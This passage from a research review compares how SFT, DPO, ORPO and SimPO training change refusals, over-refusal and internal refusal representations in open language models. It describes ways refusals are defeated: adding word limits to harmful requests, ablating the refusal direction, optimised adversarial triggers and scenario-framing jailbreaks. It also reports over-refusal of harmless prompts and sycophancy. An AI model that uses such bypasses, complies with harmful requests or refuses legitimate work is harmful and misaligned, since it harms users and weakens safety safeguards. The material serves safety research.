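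XSTest accuracy counts both refusals of unsafe prompts and answers to safe ones. It rose at the DPO stage while refusals fell on the other tests, so the models were probably refusing fewer safe prompts, though confirming this would require separate scores for safe and unsafe prompts.

### Whether refusals and over-refusals moved together in Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (Team Olmo, 2025) reports separate results for 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless jailbreak-style prompts from WildJailbreak. Each table cell gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused (H), then the percentage of harmless prompts refused (B).

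| Model | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct 7B | 80.9 / 11.9 | 72.5 / 3.6 | 69.1 / 2.0 |
| Instruct 32B | 83.5 / 13.1 | 51.5 / 0.4 | 60.5 / 1.2 |
| Think 7B | 23.4 / 0.9 | 27.5 / 1.5 | 39.0 / 1.2 |
| Think 32B | 17.6 / 0.8 | 17.5 / 0.4 | 25.6 / 0.3 |

In the Instruct models, H and B moved in the same direction at every stage. DPO lowered both, and H fell by 32 points in the 32B model. DPO changed the Think models' refusals much less. It also reduced output diversity far less in the 7B Think model than in its Instruct counterpart.

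Reinforcement learning raised H in both Think models without a measurable rise in B, which suggests the models became better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. A later version of Think 32B, version 3.1, refused far more harmful prompts (71.7%) and harmless prompts (7.7%). Its d' is about 2.0, compared with 2.1 for the earlier final version, so most of the increase in refusals seems to come from a lower threshold for refusing.

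The Instruct models' d' rose at the DPO stage, from about 2.1 to 2.4 at 7B and from 2.1 to 2.7 at 32B. This would be a better result than Zbib and colleagues got from DPO on dedicated refusal pairs, but the evidence is weak. The 32B model's B of 0.4% after DPO is one prompt out of 250. The formula for d' also assumes that the evidence of harm varies equally across harmful and harmless prompts. If its standard deviation were about 1.6 times as large across harmful prompts, a higher threshold alone would explain the 32B model's change.

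Refusals can fall without answers becoming more harmful. On HarmBench, which *Olmo 3* scores by whether a response is harmful, the Instruct models' share of safe responses rose at the DPO stage from 87.7% to 94.3% at 7B and from 90.5% to 93.9% at 32B. But their StrongREJECT safety scores, which are based on how harmful the responses are, fell from 93.5 to 89.2 at 7B and from 95.5 to 89.3 at 32B. The developers had used HarmBench to guide model development but kept StrongREJECT for later testing.

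An outside audit, *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026), also found more unsafe answers after DPO. It tested the 7B models on 436 prompts from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate, another safety benchmark. The table shows the percentage of final answers that a judge model labelled unsafe.

| Stage | Instruct, SORRY-Bench | Instruct, AILuminate | Think, SORRY-Bench | Think, AILuminate |
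|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 39.0 | 35.4 | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| DPO | 5.3 | 8.9 | 12.2 | 18.2 |
| Final | 3.9 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 15.3 |

The SFT models gave far fewer unsafe answers than the pretrained model, which fits the Gemini finding. The unsafe answer rate then rose in all four columns at the DPO stage. For the Instruct model, the increase was only about ten answers on SORRY-Bench but about 50 on AILuminate. A repeat run of the Instruct SFT model under the same settings differed by less than one percentage point on each benchmark.

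For the Think model, the audit's results conflict with those of the developers' own tests, where several scores improved at the DPO stage. The two teams used different prompts, judges and ways of generating answers. Latif and colleagues always took the most likely next token, whereas *Olmo 3* used some randomness because its developers had found that Think models degenerate quickly at low temperatures. Such degeneration could have affected the audit's Think results.

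These records come from real pipelines, which used far more data than most controlled trials. They don't isolate the effect of DPO, because the prompts, answers, learning rate and amount of training also changed between stages. For some of the Instruct pairs, Olmo 3's developers had a judge model choose the best and worst of four answers by general quality criteria. A judge model that scores full answers higher could reward compliance with a harmful request, whatever the loss function.

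### Refusals lost to helpfulness training

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro tested the effect of ordinary preference training more directly by measuring the same models before and after DPO on UltraFeedback, a collection of general preference pairs ranked by AI. They trained two versions of a partly pretrained OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters, which differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. One version finished on web text and the other on safety text, which included harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. The safety-text version lost fewer refusals during DPO. Four other versions, which finished on mathematics, synthetic educational text, writing about norms and values, or a second kind of web text, did not keep their refusals as consistently as the safety-text version.

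Repeating DPO on the web-text and safety-text versions with about 20,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, lowered refusal rates on harmful prompts less than UltraFeedback had. The rate fell by 9.1 points in the web-text version and 6.8 points in the safety-text version. The gap between the two drops was consistent across three seeds but mattered little in practice, because the safety-text version had started slightly lower and the two versions ended at about 81.4% and 80.4%. The Chatbot Arena run had only about 160 training steps, compared with 469 for UltraFeedback, so its smaller drops do not show that human votes are safer than AI rankings.

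The safety text also preserved needless refusals. During DPO on UltraFeedback, the refusal rate on the harmless prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset fell 12.8 points less in the safety-text version than in the web-text version. On OR-Bench's toxic prompts, it fell only 9.8 points less. The safety text therefore seems to have kept the model more inclined to refuse in general, rather than making it better at recognising harm. It also lowered the average score on four tests of general ability by 0.9 points. In a repeat with another 1-billion-parameter model, Pythia, both versions had the same over-refusal rate after DPO, but their starting refusal rates were less similar than in the first experiment.

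Putting the safety text after the web text limited the loss of refusals on AdvBench to 2.6 points, compared with 12.7 points when the researchers trained on the same texts in the reverse order. The protection shrank as the 500 million tokens became a smaller share of pretraining, from about nine points in the main experiment to about half a point in a model that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens.

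Reinforcement learning on simple arithmetic also reduced refusals, by 16.9 points in the web-text version and 6.1 points in the safety-text version. Both DPO and reinforcement learning can therefore weaken refusals when safety is not their target. More SFT without safety examples might do the same, but the researchers did not test this.

### Tracing harmful compliance in OLMo 2

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) identifies preference pairs that weakened refusals in OLMo 2 7B. After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests that came with an instruction about format. For example, the DPO model always refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but complied in 95% of samples when the request added "no more than 50 words". The SFT model always refused, even with the word limit. The same pattern was stronger in the 32B model.

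They traced the behaviour to particular preference pairs in four steps:

1. They found 150 harmful requests with format instructions that the SFT model refused and the DPO model answered. Both models refused these requests without the instructions.
2. They fed both models' responses through the SFT model and averaged its internal activations over each response. They subtracted the average for the refusal from the average for the harmful answer, then averaged these differences over the 150 requests. The result was a single vector, which they called a probe.
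3. For each of the 378,000 DPO pairs, they subtracted the rejected answer's average activations from the chosen answer's.
4. They ranked the pairs by how closely these differences pointed in the same direction as the probe.

Adding the probe to the SFT model's activations made it comply with more harmful requests, but only when the requests included a format instruction.

In the highest-ranked pairs, the chosen answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected answer refused. This happened partly because of how the data was built. For each prompt, GPT-4o graded answers from several models in a pool of 20, and the highest-scoring answer became the chosen one, even if the model should have refused. Some pairs had the opposite fault, including one in which the chosen answer refused to write a sarcastic review of a children's television programme.

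The researchers then changed the data and repeated DPO from the SFT model. They measured the rate of harmful answers on 120 requests with format instructions, taken from real conversations.

| Change to the DPO data | Fall in the rate of harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs with answers from four of the 20 models | 84% |

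The researchers retrained the model each time, so these results are good evidence that the data caused much of the behaviour. When they removed 30,000 pairs, ranking the pairs with the probe worked better than ranking them with a judge model or a gradient-based method, but those two methods did better when the researchers removed only a small number of pairs.

Removing the highest-ranked pairs did not noticeably harm performance in mathematics or instruction following, while swapping the answers slightly lowered mathematics scores. Both changes slightly increased over-refusal. This increase is plausible because several of the highest-ranked prompts asked for crude comedy or sexual fiction, which some developers would allow.

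SFT on the same chosen answers would also have trained the model to comply with harmful requests, so the experiment does not show that the DPO loss caused the problem. SimPO and ORPO would not avoid it either, since both also raise the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

### Removing or replacing SFT examples

SFT data can weaken refusals too, even when each example looks harmless. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) searched for such examples among the 939,343 in Tülu 3's SFT data. They compared each example's gradient with the gradients of unsafe answers, then removed the 20% of examples that matched most closely. Suffix attacks on models trained on the remaining data had success rates up to 22% lower than on models trained on the full set. This held for Qwen, Llama and Olmo models, and their general abilities were largely unaffected.

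The removed examples included failed attempts to use software tools, arithmetic word problems and simple coding tasks. A developer looking for harmful content would have little reason to remove them. Tülu 3's average safety score was highest after SFT, so an SFT mixture can make a model much safer overall even if some of its examples reduce safety.

Removing data worked less well in Google DeepMind's follow-up experiment. The researchers removed the prompts whose answers mentioned dates, about 7% of the total, but the model's confusion about the year hardly changed. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's did reduce the confusion. The pattern was similar for role-play prompts and blackmail. Neither confusion about the year nor blackmail is a refusal. The researchers also chose the prompts by their visible content, whereas Reddy and colleagues used gradients and removed a much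 larger share of the data.

Replacing the training signal also worked better than removing it in the OLMo 2 experiment, where swapping the chosen and rejected answers reduced harmful compliance more than deleting the pairs did. Developers who find training examples that weaken refusals may therefore do better to correct the answers than to drop the prompts, if they also check for over-refusal.

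## Measurements inside the model

Refusal rates from each stage of a pipeline show that a model's behaviour has changed, but not what has changed inside it. Two models with the same H and B might reach those rates in different ways, and a model might represent a request as harmful but still comply. Researchers have therefore compared the activations of models trained with SFT, DPO, ORPO and SimPO, and found differences. Few of these comparisons isolate the effect of the training method, and none of them shows that an internal signal predicts refusal discrimination better than a behavioural test does.

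### Four tools

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each token, it holds a vector called the residual stream, and every layer adds to this vector. Most layers contain attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), which transform the information at each token separately.

Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, popularised the refusal direction. At a chosen layer and token position, it is

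r = average h on harmful prompts − average h on harmless prompts

where h is the residual stream. The inner product of r with the activations for a new prompt gives that prompt a score. A high score on harmful prompts shows only a correlation, because the two sets of prompts may also differ in topic or wording. Arditi and colleagues therefore tested the direction's effect in 13 chat models. When they removed it from the activations, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. Adding a multiple of a direction to the activations is known as steering. It gives causal evidence that the direction can change refusals, but the model may not normally rely on that direction alone.

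A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property, such as whether the model is about to refuse, from a weighted sum of the model's activations. The weights are fitted to labelled examples. Probes show only correlation, because they can detect information that the model never uses.

Activation patching tests for a cause. The researcher runs the model on a harmful prompt, replaces the activations of one layer or component with those from a harmless prompt, and checks whether the model still leans towards refusing. Nguyen and colleagues measure the effect as

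effect = [L(patched) − L(harmful)] / [L(harmless) − L(harmful)]

where L is the score of the likeliest refusal token minus the score of the likeliest compliant one. Suppose L is 4 on the harmful prompt, −2 on the harmless prompt and 1 after the patch. The effect is then (1 − 4)/(−2 − 4) = 0.5, so the patch moved the model halfway to its harmless behaviour. A negative effect means that the component was holding refusal back. Patching can underestimate a component's role if other components compensate for the change, and this version measures a choice between two tokens rather than a full answer.

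A crosscoder compares two models by learning one dictionary of features for both. Each feature has one vector per model, and the crosscoder reconstructs the activations at each token from a small number of these vectors. A feature whose vector is long in one model and close to zero in the other is specific to the first model. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most. This evidence is correlational unless they also change the feature and observe what the model does.

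Two studies from 2024 used earlier versions of these methods to examine safety training. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee et al.) found that DPO made GPT-2 less toxic by training it to bypass the internal vectors that promote toxic text, without removing them. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain et al.) found that SFT, DPO and unlearning made only small changes to MLP weights, and that these changes separated the activations of safe and unsafe inputs. The activations for jailbreak prompts stayed closer to those for safe inputs, so the models treated these prompts as safe. Neither study tested SimPO or ORPO.

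### Refusal directions after SFT and ORPO

Nguyen and colleagues extracted refusal directions from their Llama, Gemma and Qwen models using 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts from Arditi and colleagues. In all three models, training moved the direction away from the starting model's, and the SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than to the direction from SFT with reasoning. In Gemma's late layers, the cosine similarity between the SFT and ORPO directions fell only from 0.8 to 0.72.

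Differences in the training prompts cannot explain this pattern, because only the two kinds of SFT shared prompts. The form of the answers seems to matter more. The pattern also fits the analysis of the loss functions, in which ORPO with λ = 0.1 is mostly SFT.

The gap between reasoning and the other two methods may come from how the responses begin. After SFT with reasoning, Gemma and Qwen began every response with a block of reasoning, even for harmless questions. If the researchers took the activations at the end of the prompt, as is usual, the activations would reflect upcoming reasoning in these models and an upcoming refusal or answer in the others. The directions could then differ even if all the models detected harm in the same way.

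The strength of the direction also varied by layer. In Llama and Qwen, it peaked around layers 22 to 30 after SFT and ORPO and then declined, but it rose gradually after SFT with reasoning. In Gemma, by contrast, the ORPO direction kept growing in the late layers.

### Which components affect refusal

Patching whole layers had the largest effects late in the network for every method. Nguyen and colleagues then examined individual components in the five layers with the largest effects. They used a gradient-based approximation, which takes little compute, to choose attention heads, then measured the effects of those heads and the MLPs by exact patching.

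In Llama, the component with the largest effect after SFT was attention head 25 in layer 30 (−0.33). After SFT with reasoning, it was the MLP in layer 31 (+0.90). After ORPO, the largest effects were spread over several MLPs, and head 25's effect was smaller, at −0.15.

Nguyen and colleagues connect this shift to the fall in attack success. Head 25's effect is negative, however, so it suppresses refusal, and disabling it should make the model refuse more. The SFT result therefore does not show that Llama's refusals depend on one fragile head. A weaker head 25 could help explain why the ORPO model resists more attacks, but the ORPO model was also trained on more safety data, which could have caused both changes.

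Gemma and Qwen did not show the same shift. In Gemma, all the tested components had similar positive effects after both SFT and ORPO, from +0.24 to +0.47. In Qwen, MLPs had the largest effects after all three methods. SFT with reasoning was the only method after which MLPs had the largest effects in all three models, but the MLP with the largest effect promoted refusal in Llama and suppressed it in Gemma (−0.44) and Qwen (−0.36).

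These patterns predict behaviour poorly. Refusal was spread across components in Gemma after both SFT and ORPO, yet 31.0% of StrongREJECT attacks succeeded after SFT and none did after ORPO. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this even spread explains why Gemma over-refuses, but Llama and Qwen lacked it and over-refused more after SFT. They also say that the Llama and Gemma SFT models are vulnerable to role play and similar attacks because effects are concentrated in attention heads, but they found no such concentration in Gemma when they measured it.

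### Steering and the proposed trade-off

If patching identifies the layers that control refusal, steering those layers should change refusal most. Nguyen and colleagues steered the models towards refusal at either the five layers with the largest patching effects or the five where the refusal direction was strongest, and measured attack success on 250 WildJailbreak prompts. The table shows attack success and MMLU accuracy, in percent, without steering and at the highest steering strength.

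| Model and method | Attack success, strongest-direction layers | MMLU | Attack success, largest-effect layers | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, SFT | 43.2 → 35.2 | 52.5 → 53.0 | 43.2 → 39.6 | 53.5 → 55.5 |
| Gemma, SFT with reasoning | 36.0 → 17.2 | 43.0 → 42.5 | 38.0 → 32.8 | 41.0 → 40.5 |
| Qwen, SFT | 32.8 → 5.6 | 59.0 → 30.0 | 31.2 → 20.4 | 58.5 → 59.0 |
| Qwen, ORPO | 16.4 → 7.6 | 49.5 → 34.0 | 18.8 → 8.4 | 57.0 → 56.5 |

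Steering at the layers where the direction was strongest usually reduced attack success more than steering at the layers with the largest patching effects, but in Qwen it also damaged general ability. For Qwen after ORPO, steering at the layers with the largest patching effects reduced attack success more and damaged general ability less. A large patching effect therefore does not reliably identify the best layer to steer.

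Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no method they tested gives a model all three of the properties they want:

- refusal that is spread over many components;
- steering towards safety that preserves general ability;
- safety behaviour that small, local edits can correct.

Gemma after ORPO is close to a counterexample. Its refusals were spread across components, and steering it towards refusal did not reduce its MMLU accuracy. Steering it away from refusal cut over-refusal from 31.6% to 20.4%, left MMLU accuracy at 45.0% and raised attack success only from 3.2% to 4.0%. The researchers say ORPO fails on the second property because it over-refuses, but their definition of that property does not include over-refusal.

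Whether this model has the third property depends on what counts as a local edit. Steering a few layers reduced over-refusal, but steering a single attention head did not (30.8% before, 33.2% after). This is unsurprising because one head can hardly control a behaviour that many components share. If "local" means a single component, the first and third properties conflict almost by definition. The researchers did not try steering several heads or any MLPs on their own, which might have worked.

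The improvement in Gemma is also somewhat uncertain. The model refused 28 fewer of 250 prompts, but about 7% of its responses changed between identical runs. However, over-refusal fell with every increase in steering strength, which would be unlikely if the change were only noise.

Llama seems to lack the second property. At a steering strength of 10, its MMLU accuracy fell to zero after both SFT and ORPO, whereas Gemma's barely changed at 20. Accuracy far below chance suggests that Llama had stopped giving usable answers, perhaps because it was refusing or producing nonsense. The comparison with Gemma may also be unfair. Both models were steered at the same strengths, but activations can differ greatly in size between models, so a strength of 10 could be a small push in one and a huge push in the other.

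The test of a single head in Llama probably had a technical fault, because the model sometimes repeated the question instead of answering even at an intervention strength of zero, which should change nothing. These experiments show that the tested models respond differently to steering, but not that the three properties are incompatible.

### Safety SFT and DPO

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, measured how safety training changed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained one copy by SFT and another by DPO, each on 1,300 harmful prompts, including several kinds of jailbreak, and 1,300 harmless ones.

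Instead of comparing harmful with harmless prompts, they compared the same prompts before and after training. At each layer they found the linear formula that best converted the old activations into the new ones:

new h ≈ W h + b

If training had changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix, I, and b would be zero. The researchers split W − I into perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the change each explained. They then counted the directions needed to explain a chosen share of the change and called this number the effective rank.

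The effective rank is the number of directions needed to describe how the changes inside the model vary between prompts. After SFT, it was one in each of the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 and returned to one in the last layer. After DPO, it kept rising until the last layer. Pan and colleagues suggest that DPO's paired data led to more diverse outputs. However, the effective rank measures variation between prompts, so it does not show that the DPO model gives more varied answers to the same prompt.

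The difference may also come from the training targets. According to the main text, the SFT model learned to write refusals, but according to an appendix, it learned to label each prompt safe or unsafe. The DPO model was trained on full answers. A model that only has to choose between two labels needs little more than one direction in its last layer, whatever the training method. The experiment therefore does not show that the difference comes from the choice between SFT and DPO.

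The evidence that refusal involves several directions is stronger. Removing the main direction at layer 25 of the SFT model left it unable to refuse. Removing a minor direction at layer 14 stopped the model from refusing one type of jailbreak, which places a harmful request in an imaginary scenario and tells the model to begin with cheerful agreement. The model still refused other types. An average difference between harmful and harmless prompts can hide such specialised directions, so two models with similar refusal directions may still differ in which jailbreaks they resist.

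DPO also seemed to disturb the model's predictions of ordinary text more than SFT did. Perplexity, which is lower when the text is more predictable to the model, was measured on answers from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. It was 7.10 before training, 6.59 after SFT and 8.42 after DPO. This does not prove that DPO made the model less capable, because a model can assign low probability to the wording of reference answers and still write good ones.

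### What the SimPO feature counts mean

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few studies to examine the internals of a model trained with SimPO. It compares Gemma-2-9b-it, Google's instruction-tuned model, with a version that SimPO's developers trained further. The abstract reports that SimPO increased safety mechanisms by 32.8% and reduced "hallucination management" by 68.5%. These figures describe changes inside the model, not changes in its behaviour.

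The SimPO model's training data had little to do with refusals. According to the model's public description, the prompts came from UltraFeedback, the general preference dataset used in the OLMo 2 experiment. Gemma-2-9b-it wrote several answers to each prompt, and a reward model chose the best and worst. The comparison can therefore show side effects of general preference training, but not how SimPO trains a model to refuse.

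Boughorbel and colleagues first trained a crosscoder directly on the two models, using activations from layer 20. They found no features that belonged to only one model. They suggest that SimPO adjusted existing behaviour without creating substantially new internal representations.

The researchers then compared each model with the pretrained Gemma that both came from, and found 113 features specific to the instruction-tuned model and 92 specific to the SimPO model. Claude 3 Opus described each feature from the texts that activated it most and sorted them into 30 categories within seven classes.

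The percentages are relative changes in each category's share of these features. Safety features rose from 16.07% of the total in the original model to 21.35% in the SimPO model, an increase of 32.8%. Boughorbel and colleagues do not report the counts for each category, but the shares fit totals of 112 categorised features in the original model and 89 in the SimPO model. The counts below are based on those totals.

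| Category | Original model | SimPO model | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and content moderation | 18 | 19 | +32.8% |
| Hallucination detection | 4 | 1 | −68.5% |
| Instruction following | 2 | 4 | +151.7% |
| All categorised features | 112 | 89 | – |

The 32.8% increase thus corresponds to one extra safety feature. If the SimPO model had kept 18, its share would still have risen by 26%, because it had fewer features in total. The difference between 18 out of 112 and 19 out of 89 could well be due to chance. The number of hallucination-detection features fell by three. Training another crosscoder or using another model to label the features could easily change such small numbers.

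Even a large increase in the feature count would not show that the model had become safer. A feature that responds to sexual content might trigger a refusal or only detect the topic. Features also differ in how often they are active and how strongly they affect the output, but a count gives them equal weight. Boughorbel and colleagues did not measure refusals in either model or test the effect of changing these features. They acknowledge that their analysis cannot establish what caused the differences in performance.

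They repeated the analysis on a DPO version of the same model and report a 9% fall in the share of safety features. They interpret this as a sign that DPO emphasises safety less than SimPO does. The reported shares are consistent with 16 safety features out of 109. Counts of 16, 18 and 19 are too close to support a ranking of the methods.

### A probe for sycophancy

*DPO Hides Sycophancy. SimPO Reorganizes It*, an undated blog post, compares DPO and SimPO on the same preference pairs. It studies sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them, so it offers only suggestive evidence about refusals.

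In one study, SFT was used to make Qwen3-8B sycophantic, and copies were then trained with DPO and SimPO on 3,074 pairs to try to reverse this. A probe fitted to the sycophantic model's activations had an average AUC of 0.677 on the DPO model and 0.503 on the SimPO model. AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The SimPO model was also less sycophantic than the DPO model.

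The SimPO model still contained the signal. A new probe fitted to that model could predict which prompts would get sycophantic answers, with an AUC of 0.731 even after the author had removed the main direction. The author interprets this as a sign that DPO's reference model preserved the old representation, while SimPO could reorganise it.

This explanation is plausible but untested. SimPO also differs from DPO in its length normalisation, margin and settings, and the author did not change the activations to see whether the old direction still affected answers. DPO's loss does not keep a model as close to its reference as the author assumes. The probe may also have failed because the sycophantic cases that remained after SimPO differed in kind from those used to fit it, since each model's own behaviour determined which prompts counted as sycophantic.

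At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, within the range SimPO's developers recommend, the model learned nothing. The reported result required a rate five times higher and three passes through the data. This supports the suspicion that a low learning rate could explain why SimPO barely changed the models in the earlier trial on unanswerable questions.

### Steering models to refuse unanswerable questions

In that trial, Suresh and colleagues also tested a direction based on the models' behaviour. They took the average activations for questions that a model had refused and subtracted the average for questions that it had answered, balancing the types of question in the two groups. The direction therefore reflects a tendency to refuse, and depends less on topic than a direction computed from harmful and harmless prompts.

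The researchers added the direction to three models under seven instruction conditions, including one with no instruction. Refusals rose in all 21 cases, by 1.1 to 15.1 points, and the 95% interval excluded zero in 20 of them. In two of the conditions, the researchers also tested random directions and directions from shuffled labels. The real direction raised refusals by 4.9 to 11.9 points more than these controls, which is good evidence that the direction itself affected refusals.

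The steered models answered all 704 requests to describe an image, and their accuracy on MMMU did not change detectably. But a request for a description is an easy test, as it was for the trained models. On 2.0–4.9% of questions, steering changed a refusal to an answer.

Without an added instruction, steering raised refusals by only 4.4 to 8.0 points, compared with 60 to 74 points for SFT. All the steering directions came from the models before post-training, so the experiment does not show whether SFT, DPO, ORPO and SimPO create different directions.

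### Whether internal signals predict refusal discrimination

In *LLM Safety Alignment Is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, Haldar and colleagues (2025) argue on theoretical grounds that preference methods in effect estimate the divergence, a kind of statistical distance, between aligned and unaligned answers. They say this explains why harmful and harmless prompts become separated inside trained models, and they propose the size of that separation as an indicator of safety. Borderline prompts can still be mixed together when the average separation is large, so the indicator needs to be checked against actual refusals.

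In their Arabic study, Zbib and colleagues extracted a refusal direction for each of five models from 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. They used separate prompts to set a threshold, then scored all the prompts in AraSafe. The AUCs ranged from 0.909 to 0.956. The thresholds ranged from 0.38 for Llama to 61.6 for Fanar, so each model needs its own threshold.

Zbib and colleagues do not compare these scores with the models' own refusals, but their published rates make the comparison possible. The next table gives d', calculated in the usual way, with each score above the threshold counted as a refusal. The last two columns give d' for the models' actual refusals. Zbib and colleagues do not say at which stage they took the directions, but they list only one per model, which suggests that they used the starting models.

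| Model | AUC | B from scores (%) | H from scores (%) | d' from scores | d' of refusals at the start | d' of refusals after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar | 0.909 | 16.5 | 82.4 | 1.90 | 1.23 | 2.36 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.940 | 14.0 | 86.8 | 2.20 | 1.87 | 2.21 |
| Llama | 0.951 | 19.5 | 93.5 | 2.37 | 2.08 | 2.23 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.955 | 6.4 | 83.3 | 2.49 | 1.91 | 2.33 |
| ALLaM | 0.956 | 27.5 | 95.0 | 2.24 | 1.95 | 2.40 |

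In all five models, the internal score separated harmful from harmless prompts better than the starting model's refusals did. For Fanar and Qwen 7B, the scores gave both a higher H and a lower B, so this result does not depend on the assumptions behind d'. If the directions come from the starting models, those models contained information about harm that their refusals did not fully reflect.

SFT removed most of this advantage. Afterwards, refusals discriminated better than the internal scores for Fanar and ALLaM, about equally well for Qwen 3B, and slightly worse for Llama and Qwen 7B. One interpretation is that SFT taught the models to use information they already contained. However, Fanar's refusals discriminated much better than its internal score, so a single direction does not capture all the information a model can learn to use.

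The scores did not reliably predict which model would discriminate best after training. Fanar had the lowest AUC but the second-highest d' after SFT. It also had the lowest d' on the behavioural test before training, so that test did not predict its rank either. Five models are too few to show which test is the better predictor.

The comparison also has measurement problems that could bias it in opposite directions. The refusal classifier overstated the models' discrimination but did not affect the internal scores, so the scores' real advantage at the start may have been larger. However, Zbib and colleagues chose the thresholds partly with synthetic harmful prompts from AraSafe, which may have favoured the scores on this benchmark.

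On present evidence, an internal score can show that a model separates harmful from harmless prompts better than its refusals suggest, but it cannot replace measurements of H and B. To test whether an internal score predicts discrimination better than behavioural d' does, researchers would need many matched models trained by SFT, DPO, ORPO and SimPO. They could measure each model's internal AUC and behavioural d' on one set of prompts, then check which better predicts d' on a new set that includes harmless prompts resembling harmful ones.

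## Tests under attack and after further fine-tuning

A model that refuses ordinary harmful requests may still answer them under attack, and it may lose its refusals when someone fine-tunes it for another task. One large comparison found that preference-optimised models resist attack far better than models trained by SFT alone, but comparisons that used the same training data for both methods have not found a consistent advantage.

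### Optimised triggers

Meade, Patel and Reddy, in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), tested 13 open chat models by adding computer-optimised strings, called triggers, to requests. They compared models trained by SFT alone with models trained for safety by preference optimisation (Llama 2, Gemma and Starling). They count RLHF as preference optimisation. None of the models had learned to refuse through SimPO or ORPO.

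Without a trigger, several of the SFT models looked almost as safe as the preference-optimised ones. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024), an earlier version of the study, gives the average share of harmful answers on five benchmarks.

| Model | Safety training | Harmful answers without a trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | Preference optimisation | 0.0 |
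| Starling-7B-β | Preference optimisation | 1.0 |
| DistilLlama2-7B | SFT on answers from Llama2-7B-Chat | 0.2 |
| Saferpaca-7B | SFT with 2,000 safety examples | 2.1 |
| SelfAlign-7B | SFT on synthetic safety data | 4.8 |
| Vicuna-7B | SFT on a larger model's answers | 12.0 |
| Koala-7B | SFT on a larger model's answers | 20.4 |

The models differed much more when attacked with triggers. After 100 optimisation steps, triggers had raised attack success by at least 40 percentage points on the SFT models, but not at all on Llama2-7B-Chat or Starling-7B-β. Triggers optimised directly on Llama2-13B-Chat raised its attack success by an average of only 4 percentage points, equivalent to one of the 25 test requests.

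The most informative case is DistilLlama2, which was trained with SFT on Llama2-7B-Chat's answers. It refused ordinary harmful requests almost as reliably as Llama2-7B-Chat but did not gain the same resistance to attack, and triggers could still make it comply. However, the training prompts were ordinary user conversations, so they may have included few attacks for the model to learn from.

The comparison does not show that preference optimisation caused the resistance. The models came from different developers, who used different data and amounts of training, and several of the preference-optimised models had also been through extensive human red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find failures). Saferpaca's safety training, with 2,000 examples, was small by comparison.

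System prompts also differed. Llama 2 and Starling ran with Meta's original safety prompt, while Vicuna had a generic one. This difference cannot explain the weakness of DistilLlama2, Saferpaca or SelfAlign, because Meade and colleagues trained all three with Meta's prompt. But Llama 2 had a high over-refusal rate when Röttger and colleagues tested it with that prompt. Meade and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, so some of Llama 2's resistance could reflect a general tendency to refuse.

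The published version of the study added one matched comparison of SFT and DPO. The researchers trained a small model, Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, on the same preference dataset with each method. Triggers worked about as quickly and as well on both versions. Meade and colleagues suggest that the model or the dataset may have been too small for DPO to work properly.

That is possible, but in the matched trial by Zhao and colleagues, optimised suffixes also worked about as well after DPO as after SFT on a larger model, Llama-3-8B. Together, these results suggest that SFT on a modest set of refusals can leave a model easy to attack, but they do not show that replacing SFT with DPO solves the problem.

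Measured resistance also depends on how many times an attacker tries. Meade and colleagues judged only one answer to each request. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three models and found that repeated sampling can produce an unsafe answer after an initial refusal. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks.

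### Resistance without over-refusal

*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) reports resistance to attack and over-refusal for two safety-trained models. STAIR-DPO, trained with DPO, resisted most attacks well but answered only 64.0% of the safe XSTest prompts. ReSA-SFT, trained by SFT to check its answers for safety, answered 96.4% and had better average resistance across the attacks, although STAIR-DPO did slightly better on a few. The models had different training data, so this is not a fair test of SFT against DPO, but it does show that SFT can produce strong resistance without heavy over-refusal.

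DPO can also reduce both kinds of error. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) trained models for safety in many languages, first with SFT and then with DPO. The two stages had different effects on Apertus-8B, an open multilingual model. The ranges below cover different breakdowns of the results.

| Stage | Change in attack success (points) | Change in over-refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | −2.6 to −10.2 | −0.8 to +2.9 |
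| DPO after SFT | −0.5 to −4.0 | −5.8 to −11.1 |

SFT accounted for most of the fall in attack success in most of these breakdowns, and DPO mainly reduced needless refusals. Because DPO lowered both rates, it probably made the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, whereas in the Arabic trials it mostly moved the threshold for refusing. The preference pairs may explain the difference, since the model being trained had written the answers itself and 53,184 of the 58,272 pairs were for harmless prompts.

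ORPO likewise lowered both attack success and over-refusal compared with SFT in the trial by Nguyen and colleagues, but on unequal training data.

### Harmless fine-tuning with six methods

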